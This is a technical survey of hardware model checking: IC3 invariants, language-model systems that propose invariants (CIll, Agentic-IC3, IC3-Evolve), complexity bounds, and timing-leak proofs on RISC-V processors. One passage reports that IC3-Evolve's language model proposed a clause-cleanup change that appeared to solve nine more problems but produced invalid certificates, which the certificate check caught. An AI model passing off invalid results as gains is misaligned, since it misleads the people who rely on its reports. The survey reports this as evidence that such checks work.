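The length of an invariant also depends on the language in which a tool has to write it, as in the circuit from Su and colleagues that adds three inputs, a, b and c, in two different orders. The full circuit has six registers of W bits each, all 0 at the start, and ignores overflow:

r1' = a + b, r2' = c

r3' = a + c, r4' = b

d1' = r1 + r2, d2' = r3 + r4

The property is d1 = d2. It is not inductive, because a state can satisfy it while r1 + r2 differs from r3 + r4, so the next state violates it. Adding r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 makes the combined property inductive. This equation holds at the start, and after any step both sides equal a + b + c.

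No looser condition on the four registers would work, because any four values that break the equation lead directly to a violation. Any four values that satisfy it can appear after a single step, with c = r2, b = r4 and a = r1 − r4. IC3 therefore has to describe the reachable states exactly, whereas a very rough description was enough for the 1,000-bit token ring.

Now suppose the invariant has to be an "and" of clauses over single bits. The lowest bit of a sum is 1 when exactly one of the two lowest bits being added is 1. The lowest bits of the two sums therefore agree only if the lowest bits of r1, r2, r3 and r4 contain an even number of 1s. Of the 16 combinations, eight have an odd number of 1s, and excluding each one takes a separate clause of four literals. To exclude 1,0,0,0, for example, we need "r1's bit is 0, or r2's is 1, or r3's is 1, or r4's is 1". Leaving out any literal would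 also exclude a combination with an even number of 1s, which the circuit can reach.

The second bit also depends on the carries. The four second bits must contain an odd number of 1s if exactly one of the two additions carries, and an even number otherwise. Exactly one addition carries when the lowest bits are 1,1,0,0 or 0,0,1,1, and each of these cases needs eight clauses. The other six permitted combinations of lowest bits can share clauses in pairs, which adds three groups of eight. The second bit therefore takes 40 more clauses.

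The growth rate that Su and colleagues give for the whole invariant, at least 2^W clauses, is wrong, however. It would be right if the clauses had to work out each carry from the bottom up. They don't, because the two sums have to agree at every position, and this agreement reveals the carries:

- At any position, the carries into the two additions differ exactly when the four bits there contain an odd number of 1s.
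- When they differ, the addition that receives the carry is the one with more 1s at the position below.
- Knowing the carries into a position and the bits there, we can tell whether the carries into the next position differ.

Each position can therefore be checked with at most 2,048 clauses that use only its own four bits and the eight bits at the two positions below. The total grows in proportion to W, so 64-bit registers need at most about 131,000 clauses. That is long compared with one equation, but far fewer than 2^64 clauses.

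IC3 might still not find those clauses. Suppose it has to exclude the state in which r1 has only its top bit set and the other registers are 0. If it drops the right literals, it reaches a clause about the top three positions, with at most 12 literals. But it could instead drop all the lower bits of r1 and r3 and keep those of r2 and r4. The resulting clause can't be shortened any further, and for 32-bit registers it has 66 literals. If IC3 used only clauses of that length, it would need at least 2^34 of them, about 17 billion, to exclude the states in which the two sums differ only in the top bit. The number of clauses can therefore grow exponentially because of how IC3 searches, even when a fairly short formula exists.

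Some facts about sums, such as that r1 + r2 doesn't overflow, do require exponentially many clauses if no extra variables are added. The sum overflows when both registers have a 1 at some position and at least one of them has a 1 at every higher position. For each starting position, a separate clause has to exclude each choice of which register has the 1 at each higher position. This takes 2^W − 1 clauses in total, or about 4.3 billion for 32-bit registers. An arithmetic formula can state the same condition in one line, and adding variables for the carries makes the number of clauses proportional to W.

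rIC3's option of using internal signals provides some extra variables of this kind. In the adder circuit, Su and colleagues explain, it may make the sums r1 + r2 and r3 + r4 available, but usually not the statement that they are equal. IC3 then has to assemble the equality bit by bit, and a run that succeeds with one random seed may fail with another.

### Language models that propose invariants

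The equation r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 is easy to see in the circuit's source code but hard to see once a tool has translated the code into single bits. Several groups have therefore asked language models to propose invariants from the source code and used a solver to check every proposal.

The high success rate that Peled and colleagues reported came from mostly small designs. In a version of their study with 94 tasks, the models solved 82, but the prompts had included solutions to 17 of the tasks as worked examples. Excluding those tasks, they solved 65 of 77. Many individual proposals were wrong. GPT-5, which solved the most tasks, made 1,053 proposals when it could revise them after feedback. The checker found that 767 were correct for at least the first 30 steps and 435 were inductive by themselves. The models often failed when a task needed an extra fact about overflow or an uninitialised variable.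 For two of the 12 unsolved tasks, a model had found a correct answer, but the checker ran out of time.

CIll, built by Su and colleagues, adds counterexamples to this process. A language model, ChatGPT-5.2, reads the design and proposes helper invariants. Bounded model checking searches for runs that violate them, then IC3 and k-induction try to prove the remaining invariants. If a proof fails, the model receives a counterexample to induction and revises its proposals. The model is not allowed to change the design or add assumptions, since either could make a false property provable.

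Su and colleagues tried CIll on three processors using the checks in RISCV-Formal, an open-source framework for testing whether a processor follows the RISC-V instruction set. They first gave conventional tools five hours per check, then ran CIll on the checks those tools had not solved.

| Processor | How it executes instructions | Lines of code | Checks | Left by conventional tools | Then proved with CIll |
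|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | in a single stage | 1,325 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | over several cycles | 2,494 | 85 | 38 | 38 |
| SERV | one bit at a time | 3,161 | 42 | 33 | 0 |

One of the PicoRV32 proofs finished after the time limit. The proofs used between 2 and 44 helper invariants each. Invariants for one instruction often helped with another. After Su and colleagues matched the variable names by hand, CIll could adapt a proof for subtraction to the comparison instructions in about ten minutes.

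In the checks for multiplication and division, RISCV-Formal replaces the arithmetic with simpler bitwise operations, called ALTOPS. A proof then shows that PicoRV32 handles the rest of the instruction correctly, such as using the right operands and storing the result in the right place, but not that its arithmetic is correct. With the real arithmetic, CIll failed on all eight multiplication and division instructions because the bit-level formulas for 32-bit multiplication were too hard for the solver.

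CIll failed on SERV for a different reason. Addition on SERV takes roughly one cycle per bit, so a wrong invariant may not fail until nearly 100 cycles into a run. Bounded model checking often couldn't search that far, so the language model got little useful feedback. SERV has less than two and a half times as many lines of code as NERV, yet the conventional tools failed on 79% of its checks and only 5% of NERV's. The number of cycles an instruction takes seems to matter more here than the size of the design, although three processors are too few to separate the two effects.

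*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts a language-model agent inside IC3. Whenever IC3 needs to generalise, the agent proposes facts about whole registers instead of dropping literals, and a solver checks them before they enter a frame. The agent can also define new quantities to watch or abandon earlier proposals that have not helped.

In one example, two copies of a controller receive partly different data, and the property is that both always finish at the same time. IC3 has to exclude a state in which the first copy is done while the second is still working. A conventional tool generalised this to "the lowest bit of the first copy's state is 0", which stops being true as soon as the controller can finish. The agent proposed that the two copies are always in the same state, which belongs in the final invariant. In another example, the agent had to compare two queues that store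 their entries differently. It defined a new quantity, the number of entries in one queue, and used it to relate the two queues.

With an hour for each of 14 benchmarks, Agentic-IC3 solved ten, while rIC3 and A-IC3 solved five each. All the conventional tools failed on four of those ten, including a floating-point divider and one check each on NERV and PicoRV32. However, Fan and colleagues had mostly chosen problems that were hard for conventional IC3, and they gave each tool one processor core, while rIC3 runs 16 configurations at once in the competition. The agent was also slow, taking 87% of the running time on the solved problems. A multiplier benchmark that rIC3 proved in 3 seconds took Agentic-IC3 21 seconds.

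The four failures were all processor checks, three on PicoRV32 and one on SERV. In the check on PicoRV32's subtraction instruction, the agent repeatedly confused values from different instructions. Fan and colleagues suggest letting it add registers that store past values, so it can follow one instruction from start to finish. CIll had proved the same kind of check, but it took about three and a half hours.

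*IC3-Evolve* carries more risk than these three systems because its language model, GPT-5-Codex, rewrites parts of the model checker's own code. The model started from a simple version of IC3 and proposed changes over 200 rounds. The final program solved 94 of 100 competition problems not used in its development, up from 75 for the original. On 302 industrial problems, it solved 225, compared with 187 for the original and 182 for a version of rIC3 with a general-purpose SAT solver.

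Every change had to pass a certificate check on each benchmark that the new program solved. Late in the first hundred rounds, the language model proposed a new way of cleaning up clauses, and the changed program appeared to solve nine more problems. That gain would have been enough for the system to adopt the change on performance alone, but some of the certificates were invalid, so the system rejected it.

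## Small systems with no short or findable invariant

Small circuits that are hard to check are rare in the competition's benchmarks but easy to construct. One example is a 256-bit register that starts at 0 and at each step replaces its contents with their SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. The safety property is that the register never holds a particular value v.

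If the property is true, the set of reachable states is an inductive invariant that proves it. Cryptographers usually assume that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. If so, the register goes through about 4 × 10^38 different values before one repeats. Computing them at a hundred million steps per second would take more than 10^23 years, and extra computers wouldn't help because each step depends on the result of the one before. Nobody knows a short formula that describes these values.

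A proof doesn't need to describe them exactly, since it only has to exclude v and every value that eventually leads to v. Under the same assumption, about 37% of target values have no predecessor, so for them "the register does not show v" is already inductive. More than 97% of targets have fewer than a thousand values that eventually lead to them, and a list of those values to exclude would be a short invariant. But finding the list, or checking that it is complete, requires searching for inputs that hash to a given output. IC3 would get stuck on its first query, which looks for a state that leads to v.

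For a randomly chosen target, the property is therefore almost certainly true and very probably has a short inductive invariant. The register still lacks structure, because structure requires an invariant that a program can feasibly check.

No theorem guarantees that inverting SHA-256 will stay hard. US security agencies warned in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the National Security Agency's accompanying guidance was about replacing encryption methods.

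A shift register with a million bits starts with every bit at 0. Each step moves all the bits one place along and takes in a new bit at the front, and a filter on the input never lets in two 1s in a row. The property to prove is that the last two bits are never both 1, and the invariant is that no two neighbouring bits are ever both 1. This takes 999,999 clauses of two literals each. As in the token ring, the solver can check each clause from the one before it, and it can check the first from the filter. The number of reachable states has 208,988 digits, compared with 39 for the hash register.

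### Circuits with no short invariant

The hash register probably has a short invariant that nobody can find, but some safe circuits seem to have no short invariant. The argument starts from the fact that deciding whether a circuit is safe is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently.

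A recursive search shows that circuit safety is in PSPACE. To check whether a circuit can get from state s to state t in at most 2^k steps, the program tries every possible midpoint m and tests whether the circuit can get from s to m, and from m to t, in at most 2^(k−1) steps each. A circuit with n state bits can get to any reachable state within 2^n steps, so this halving goes n levels deep. The program stores only a few n-bit states at each level, so it needs memory proportional to n², although its running time is enormous.

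For the other direction, we can turn any program that runs in limited memory into a circuit whose registers hold its memory and whose transition relation carries out one step of the program. If we define the bad states as those in which the program outputs "yes", the circuit is safe exactly when the program never does. A method that decided safety quickly for every circuit would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

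The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by the form of the question. The first level, NP, contains questions of the form "is there a y such that…", where the rest is easy to check. The second level, written Σ₂, contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for every x, …". Higher levels alternate "there is" and "for every" more times, and PSPACE allows any number of alternations.

If every safe circuit had an inductive invariant no longer than some fixed polynomial in the circuit's size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. A circuit would then be safe exactly when there was a short formula Inv such that, for every pair of states, initiation and consecution held and Inv implied the property. This is a Σ₂ question, because we could guess the formula and check it with one SAT query. Circuit safety is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE, which contains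 the whole polynomial hierarchy, would also be a Σ₂ question.

Complexity theorists generally believe no such collapse happens. If they are right, then for any polynomial limit on length, some safe circuit has only longer invariants. The argument applies to any language in which a program can quickly evaluate a formula on a given state. The adder pipeline has a one-line invariant in arithmetic, but no language of this kind would have a short invariant for every safe circuit.

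Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than Σ₂. A proof would also separate PSPACE from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as P and PSPACE.

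### Finding an invariant when a short one exists

Even when a short invariant exists, finding it can be hard. Lahiri and Qadeer (2009), in *Complexity and algorithms for monomial and clausal predicate abstraction*, recast the search as the yes-or-no question of whether an invariant of a certain form can be built from a given list of candidate facts. They showed that if the invariant has to be a single "and" or a single "or" of facts from the list, the question is no harder than checking an invariant that someone has already written. For more general forms, they proved that the question is at least as hard as any in Σ₂.

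The Houdini algorithm handles the "and" case. It starts with every candidate fact, removes any that are false initially, and then repeatedly removes any that a step can break while all the remaining facts hold. The remaining facts form the largest inductive subset of the list, and the algorithm needs at most about one round per fact. Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, note that the same method works for invariants made of clauses with a fixed maximum length, because we can list all such clauses. For n state bits there are 2n² clauses with one or two literals, so a token ring of 1,000 bits gives two million candidates. This growth is polynomial, but the million-bit shift register gives two trillion candidates, which is too many to be practical.

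Feldman and colleagues proved that deciding whether an invariant with polynomially many clauses exists is Σ₂-complete when clauses can be any length. For the proof, they built a circuit from any question of the form "is there a y such that φ(y, x) is true for every x?", where y and x have k bits each. The circuit has registers for y and x and three one-bit flags, 2k + 3 bits in all. It goes through the values of y in order and, for each, tries every x. The first flag records whether some x has failed for the current y. The second stays at 1 until the circuit has found a y that works for every x. If the second flag is still 1 after the last y, the circuit sets the third flag, which marks an error.

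The circuit is safe exactly when a suitable y exists. Let v be the first one. The invariant then consists of three statements:

- The error flag is 0.
- While the second flag is 1, y is at most v.
- If the second flag is 1 and an x has failed for the current y, then y is less than v.

This invariant needs at most 2k + 1 clauses. Every safe circuit in the family has an invariant this short, but writing it down requires knowing v, the answer to the original question. Finding the invariant is therefore as hard as finding v.

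### How many queries a search needs

Feldman and colleagues also studied a model in which the algorithm can't read the transition relation. It can only choose two formulas, α and β, and query whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β. The queries that IC3 sends to its solver have this form. They proved that for any algorithm limited to such queries, some circuit in their family requires at least 2^k of them. With k = 64, the circuits have 131 state bits and their invariants have at most 129 clauses, yet the algorithm may need more than 10^19 queries.

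In the proof, someone answers the queries without having fixed φ in advance, and says "no" whenever some φ consistent with the earlier answers allows it. Each "no" needs only one step as a counterexample, and that step depends on the value of φ for at most one combination of y and x. Fewer than 2^k queries therefore fix φ for fewer than 2^k combinations. The "yes" answers add no restrictions, because the person gives them only when every remaining φ forces them.

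The rest of φ can be filled in two ways. If φ is true for every combination not yet fixed, the circuit is safe, because there are 2^k values of y, so at least one has no fixed combinations, and φ is true for that y with every x. If φ is false for every combination not yet fixed, the circuit is unsafe, because every y has 2^k values of x, at least one of them is not fixed, and φ fails there. The algorithm received the same answers in both cases, so it must give the wrong verdict in one of them.

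This result doesn't depend on an unproved complexity assumption, and it holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between queries. It therefore rules out a generalisation method that would make IC3 efficient on every circuit with a short invariant. Feldman and colleagues extended the result to interpolation, if the unrolling has polynomial depth.

The circuits in the proof have few registers but may need a great many gates. To defeat an algorithm that makes a million queries, for example, φ may have to treat up to a million combinations as special cases. The bound also doesn't apply to tools that read the design, such as CIll, whose language model proposes invariants from the source code. The Σ₂ result still applies to CIll.

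The form of the queries can matter greatly. Feldman and colleagues describe a version of the even counter with n extra bits that never change and that determine which of the n register bits is the lowest. Each step adds an even number chosen by the inputs, and the property is that the register is never all 1s. The invariant has one clause for each position, stating that its bit is 0 if that position is the lowest. A simplified IC3 with a single frame finds all n clauses in about n² queries.

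An algorithm that could only propose complete invariants and receive a counterexample to induction each time would need exponentially many proposals in the worst case for a family of systems that includes this one. IC3 does better because it can test whether an individual clause holds after one step from the initial states. One step can reach any reachable value in this example, so a clause that passes the test always holds. This shortcut wouldn't work for a system that takes many steps to get to its reachable states.

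### Unbounded numbers

When state variables can hold arbitrarily large numbers, two of them are enough to make safety undecidable. A two-counter machine has two non-negative integers and a fixed list of instructions, which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another instruction if it is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such a machine can carry out any computation. A few integers can encode a computer's memory, and one counter can hold integers x, y and z as 2^x × 3^y × 5^z. Adding 1 to x then means doubling that counter, using the second as scratch space, and x is 0 exactly when the packed number is odd. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine ever reaches a given instruction.

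No algorithm can decide safety for all two-counter machines, so some safe ones have no inductive invariant in linear integer arithmetic, where formulas can add and compare integers but not multiply variables together. A program can always check whether a formula in this language is an inductive invariant for a given machine. If every safe machine had one, we could decide safety by running the machine one step at a time and testing another formula after each step, until we found either an error or an invariant.

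The Collatz conjecture is a famous open problem about a system with a single variable. The Collatz map halves an even number and sends an odd number n to 3n + 1, and the conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1. Equivalently, every non-empty invariant set, meaning a set of positive integers closed under the map, contains 1. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, lists a September 2026 proof that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, but describes the full conjecture as open.

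Affine programs can have any number of variables, but their instructions are more restricted. Each instruction sets variables to sums of multiples of the variables plus a constant, such as x := 2x + 3y − 1, and the program may take any branch at any time. In 1976 Michael Karr gave an algorithm that finds every linear equation that always holds at each point in such a program. One way to do this is to track the smallest flat space (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains the reachable states found so far. With d variables, this space can grow at most d times at each point in the program, so the computation stays manageable when d is large.

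*Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs* (Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute all the polynomial equations as well. In Bradley's first example, where each step adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y, the reachable points (1,1), (2,2), (3,4) and (4,7) do not lie on a line, so Karr's algorithm finds no equation. They all satisfy 2y = x² − x + 2, which is inductive and implies y ≥ 1 because x² − x is never negative for an integer x.

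For a loop that repeatedly applies one linear map M, *Simple Linear Loops* (2024) notes that the smallest set S defined by polynomial equations and containing all reachable states is always inductive. The states that M sends into S also form a set defined by polynomial equations, and that set contains every reachable state. Since S is the smallest such set, the other set contains all of S, so M never takes a state in S outside S.

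Two-counter machines are harder to analyse than affine programs because they can test whether a counter is 0, not because of how many variables they have. Their other operations, adding and subtracting 1, are affine. An analysis can ignore the tests and treat both branches as possible. Any invariant it finds is still valid for the real program, but may be too weak to prove the property. Multiplying variables also makes analysis harder. *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (2023) cites a proof that no algorithm can compute all the polynomial equations for programs that combine polynomial updates with branches.

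### Worst cases and designed systems

These theorems apply to whole classes of systems, so they don't settle how hard any particular system is. PSPACE-completeness, for example, implies nothing about a single 256-bit register. In the lower bound on queries, the hard circuit depends on the algorithm, so a circuit that is hard for one algorithm may be easy for another.

Experience with other hard problems also suggests caution. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow writes that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up on a problem and is now a reason to try other approaches, because tools solve many practical instances well. Fortnow adds that no algorithm can determine in general what a program computes, yet people have understood how most well-designed programs work, or at least how they were meant to work. Fortnow considers neural networks different because,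 for the most part, we can study them only through their inputs and outputs.

Even a solution to P versus NP might not change much for model checking. Fortnow observes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while SAT solvers worked well on the problems people care about. An algorithm discussed on Fortnow's blog in October 2026 supports this view. It refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow satisfiability algorithms must be, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it will never beat the method practical SAT solvers already use.

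Designers also have reasons to avoid the hardest cases. The engineers who build a processor usually have an argument for why it works, and an invariant can often make that argument precise. A hash function, by contrast, is useful because nobody can find regularities in it. Chips do contain hash circuits, but most of their safety properties don't depend on the hash's value, so an engineer can replace the hash circuit with one that may output any value. If a property holds for the altered chip, it also holds for the original, and the solver doesn't have to analyze the hash.

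But theory does not explain why proofs succeed on designed systems. Feldman (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Learning Inductive Invariants*, describes SAT-based search algorithms as successful in practice but not well understood. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (2022) gives some algorithms with proven limits on the number of SAT queries, but notes that earlier results of this kind were scarce and covered only simple forms of invariant.

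## Proving an out-of-order processor safe for secret data

The Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM) is an open-source RISC-V processor that starts each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. A table called the reorder buffer records the original order so that results still take effect in sequence. Other tables record which registers each instruction is waiting for. Several parts of the processor update these tables at once, so BOOM is much harder to model-check than the small processors on which Su and colleagues tested CIll.

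BOOM comes in several sizes, from Small to Mega. They share one pipeline structure but differ in table sizes and in the numbers of registers and execution units. Proofs for the whole range therefore show what happens when the number of state variables grows but the design's organisation stays the same.

### Instructions that leak through timing

Some instructions take longer for some values than for others. A divider may finish early on easy operands, and a load is faster when its address is already in the cache. An attacker who can time a program may be able to work out the values it handled. Programmers of cryptographic software therefore keep secrets away from such instructions, so they need to know which ones are unsafe on a given processor.

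Dinesh, Parthasarathy and Fletcher (2024) argue in *CONJUNCT* that it is getting harder to know which instructions are safe to use on secret data, because newer optimisations can make the timing of ordinary instructions depend on data. One optimisation runs two arithmetic instructions together only when both have small operands, so an engineer who studied each instruction separately would miss the leak.

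Safety is a property of a set of instructions, and it depends on which state variables are chosen as secret and which as observable by an attacker. The set is safe if, for every sequence of instructions drawn from it, any two runs of that sequence from starting states that differ only in the secrets have matching observable variables in every cycle. The observable variable is often the signal that shows whether an instruction completes in the current cycle.

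### Two copies of one machine

Whether a processor leaks secrets depends on how two runs compare. No single run can violate this property, so it is not a safety property of the processor. For example, a division that takes 20 cycles is a leak only if the same division would have taken a different time with another secret. The usual solution is to build a circuit containing two copies of the processor, give both the same public inputs, and let only their secrets differ. Requiring the copies' observable signals to agree is then an ordinary safety property of the combined circuit, which IC3 can try to prove.

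The second copy doubles the number of state variables and squares the number of possible states. In SmallBOOM, the floating-point unit has about 13,000 one-bit registers and the module that assigns registers to instructions has about 2,600. Across both copies, these two parts alone contribute more than 30,000 state bits to the combined circuit.

The invariants, however, can be simple, because many of the facts in them state only that some register has the same value in both copies. *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy processor that has an adder that always takes the same time and a divider whose time varies. If programs may only add, two useful facts are that instructions waiting for the adder become ready at the same time in both copies and that the divider's queue is always empty. Neither fact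 involves the sums the adder computes. CIll failed on real 32-bit multiplication because its proof had to cover the product, but a timing proof needs only the fact that the multiplier's speed doesn't depend on its operands.

### From Houdini to H-Houdini

*H-Houdini* (Dinesh, Zhu and Fletcher, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding such invariants in large designs. The algorithm builds on Houdini, the method from the previous section for pruning a list of candidate facts.

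A small machine shows how the two differ. It has four registers, all 0 at the start:

- v is 1 if the adder holds an instruction.
- q is 1 if the divider holds an instruction.
- d holds an operand, which is secret.
- done is 1 if an instruction is finishing.

At each step, done becomes 1 if v is 1, or if q is 1 and d is even. The values of v and q depend only on the incoming instruction, and programs may only add, so q stays at 0. We want to prove that done is always the same in both copies. The candidates are "v is the same", "d is the same", "done is the same" and "q is 0 in both copies".

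Houdini first checks all four candidates together. It removes "d is the same", because the two copies can load different secrets. The remaining three pass the second check, so they form an inductive invariant that includes the property. Each check is easy with four registers, but on a processor it is one query about both complete copies and every remaining candidate.

H-Houdini works backwards from the property, so it never has to check the whole machine at once. Only v, q and d can affect done in one step, so it searches for support among the candidates about those registers. A small query shows that "v is the same" and "q is 0" are enough. It then does the same search for each fact and finds that neither needs support, because v and q depend only on the incoming instruction.

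H-Houdini's first choice of support can be wrong. If it had relied on "d is the same" to support "done is the same", it would have found nothing to support "d is the same", discarded it and looked for other support. Separate branches of the search can run in parallel, and when two need the same fact, the second can reuse the first's result.

### Why the small checks give one invariant

Let H be the "and" of all the facts that H-Houdini keeps. Every fact p in H is true initially and has some supporting facts, also in H. Writing Sₚ for the "and" of those supporting facts, H-Houdini has checked that:

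Sₚ ∧ p ∧ T ⇒ p'

In any state that satisfies H, both Sₚ and p are true, so p is still true after a step. The same argument applies to every fact in H, so H ∧ T ⇒ H', which is the consecution condition for the whole invariant. Initiation holds because every fact is true at the start.

Facts can support each other in a circle, as the three clauses for the token ring did, because each query assumes facts before the step and proves one fact after it. Results can also be reused safely, because adding facts to H can't invalidate an earlier check, and discarding a fact affects only the facts whose proofs used it.

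Like Houdini, the method can use only the candidates it has. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) gives an example in which Houdini removes a true fact about a loop because the candidate list lacks the other facts needed to prove it. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a set of instructions is unsafe.

### VeloCT on Rocketchip and BOOM

VeloCT uses H-Houdini to prove which instructions are safe for secret data. For Rocketchip, a RISC-V processor that runs instructions in order, it found an invariant in under 10 seconds. *H-Houdini* reports that this is 2,880 times faster than the previous best, which implies that the earlier analysis took up to about eight hours. VeloCT was the first tool to handle BOOM, taking 6.95 minutes for the smallest version and 199.1 minutes for the Mega version. Dong and colleagues report that it used 160 processor cores.

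The figure of 2,880 compares VeloCT with an earlier tool for finding safe instructions, not with model checking in general. In *SecIC3*, Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary version of IC3 could prove a similar timing property of Rocketchip in 4 seconds once they had restricted the instructions. Rocketchip may not have needed a special algorithm for the proof itself, so BOOM is the stronger evidence for H-Houdini.

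The proofs still needed human input. The earlier tool, ConjunCT, needed eight annotations from someone who knew Rocketchip's design, as well as a template for its candidate facts. A typical candidate is that secrets may enter a register only if other registers have certain values. VeloCT needed no annotations for Rocketchip, but *H-Houdini* describes the BOOM proofs as only "mostly" automatic. VeloCT also takes its candidates from templates, and Dong and colleagues doubt that those templates and annotations would work for other security properties.

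### Leaving out what the processor computes

Dong and colleagues first ran rIC3 on two copies of SmallBOOM without any help, and it produced no answer in 24 hours. They stopped another run after an hour to examine the facts it had collected. More than 70% described how a single copy works, such as the state of a reorder-buffer entry when its instruction has just finished. Most of these facts were true but useless for the security proof.

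The solution was to replace parts of the processor with much simpler models. Two copies of a module that start in the same state and receive the same inputs must produce the same outputs, whatever the module computes. The simplified model therefore stores one bit, which stays at 1 as long as the two copies have received identical inputs. While the bit is 1 and the current inputs match, the outputs must match. Otherwise they can be anything. For the reorder buffer, this one bit replaces two copies of a large table.

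The model allows everything the real module can do, so a proof that uses it also holds for the real processor. But the model can be too loose. For example, an adder receives secret operands, so the inputs to its two copies differ, and the model then allows their finishing times to differ too. An engineer can tighten the model by specifying that the finishing time depends only on when instructions arrive, but a separate proof about the adder has to confirm this.

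In the proof of safe instructions, Dong and colleagues simplified 42 modules, and only 10 needed a separate proof. The proof for the floating-point unit timed out when they tried it in one piece, but took 2.1 seconds after they simplified the unit's submodules. The times below are for the whole proof, with separate parts running in parallel.

| Version of BOOM | Safe instructions | Protection against speculative leaks |
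|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 s | 2 min 57 s |
| Medium | 3 min 27 s | 13 min 6 s |
| Large | 7 min 12 s | 38 min 19 s |
| Mega | 15 min 24 s | 2 h 51 min |

For safe instructions, Mega took about a twelfth of VeloCT's time and needed 11 cores instead of 160, although someone had to choose the simplified models. The number of facts in the invariant grew roughly in proportion to the size of the processor, and most of these facts had fewer than five literals. Proof time grew faster, and Dong and colleagues call its growth exponential, but they plot it against the named versions rather than the number of state bits, so the rate is uncertain.

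### Changing the processor to make the proof easier

The last column of the table is about speculation, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but by then it may have loaded a secret that affected timing. The property is that if a program would never load a secret without speculation, it doesn't leak one when the processor speculates.

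Dong and colleagues added a queue that holds each loaded value until its load instruction completes. They numbered the queue's entries in the same way as the reorder buffer's, so the security argument works even if the reorder buffer completes instructions in the wrong order. They therefore didn't have to verify how the buffer keeps instructions in order, which is hard to do. With this protection, benchmark programs ran 28.0% slower on average than on the unprotected processor.

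A second design delays a value only when the next instruction could leak it, which reduced the slowdown to 22.7%. It has to track which loads each register's value depends on. Earlier versions of this defence recorded only the most recent load, so a proof had to cover the order of instructions. Dong and colleagues recorded all the loads, which made the proof easier because their order no longer mattered. The table that holds this record needs about four times as many one-bit registers as the module that assigns registers, while the earlier versions added two to two and a half times that module's area.

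Even so, they could not complete this proof on any standard version of BOOM. They succeeded only on TinyBOOM, a cut-down version with a four-entry reorder buffer. That proof took 12.5 hours, and they had to assume several facts, including that the processor assigns registers correctly. MegaBOOM with the first defence was therefore easier to verify than TinyBOOM with the second. The second proof needed many long facts connecting different parts of the processor, and the simplified models could not remove them.

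### Using the symmetry of the two copies

SecIC3 changes IC3 itself to use the symmetry between the two copies. Swapping the copies turns any reachable state into another reachable state, so whenever IC3 learns a clause about the first copy, SecIC3 can add the matching clause about the second without another query.

For each pair of matching registers, SecIC3 also adds a bit that is 1 when their values differ. Ordinary IC3 needs 2n clauses to state that two n-bit registers are equal, two for each bit position. With the extra bit, one clause is enough.

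Tan and colleagues tested SecIC3 on ten designs with a one-hour time limit. They built it on two existing versions of IC3 and tried seven configurations of each. The table gives the best times with and without their changes for five of the designs. The sizes include both copies of the design.

| Design | State bits | Gates | Ordinary IC3 | SecIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketchip | 9,026 | 123,774 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |
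| Secure enclave | 2,866 | 1,199,964 | 92.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Cache | 718 | 5,630 | 970.2 s | 44.0 s |
| Floating-point divider | 836 | 9,531 | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Floating-point multiplier | 512 | 18,128 | over 1 h | over 1 h |

SecIC3 was 2.0 to 49.3 times as fast on the eight designs it could prove. These figures are flattering because they use the best configuration for each design, which a user would not know in advance. On Rocketchip, every configuration built on rIC3 was slower than rIC3 alone.

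Among the ten designs in the table, neither the number of state bits nor the number of gates predicts how hard a design is to prove, though ten designs are too few to establish a general rule. Rocketchip has almost 18 times as many state bits as the floating-point multiplier, yet ordinary IC3 proved it in seconds and failed on the multiplier. The secure enclave has by far the most gates, and SecIC3 took less than two seconds on it.

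### Limits of the timing proofs

A proof that a set of instructions is safe applies only to programs made entirely of those instructions. Many of the facts in the SmallBOOM proof are that signals connected with branches are never active, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary programs that branch on public data. Dinesh and colleagues explain that their method won't wrongly approve a program that mixes safe and unsafe instructions, but it may fail to approve a harmless mixture. *Scalable Verification With Applications to Hardware Security* (2025) describes a tool that avoids some unsafe instructions, such as division, by rewriting them as sequences of safe ones.

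The result also depends on the exact design. Dinesh and colleagues took a small processor called Ibex and tried two versions of an optimisation that reuses earlier results. Only one version made more instructions unsafe, so engineers have to repeat the proof after such a change.

Someone also has to choose which signals to treat as visible to an attacker. The proof gives no protection against an attacker who can measure something else, such as activity in a shared cache that the model leaves out. The circuit that Dong and colleagues verified contains BOOM's core but treats data arriving from memory as an outside input.

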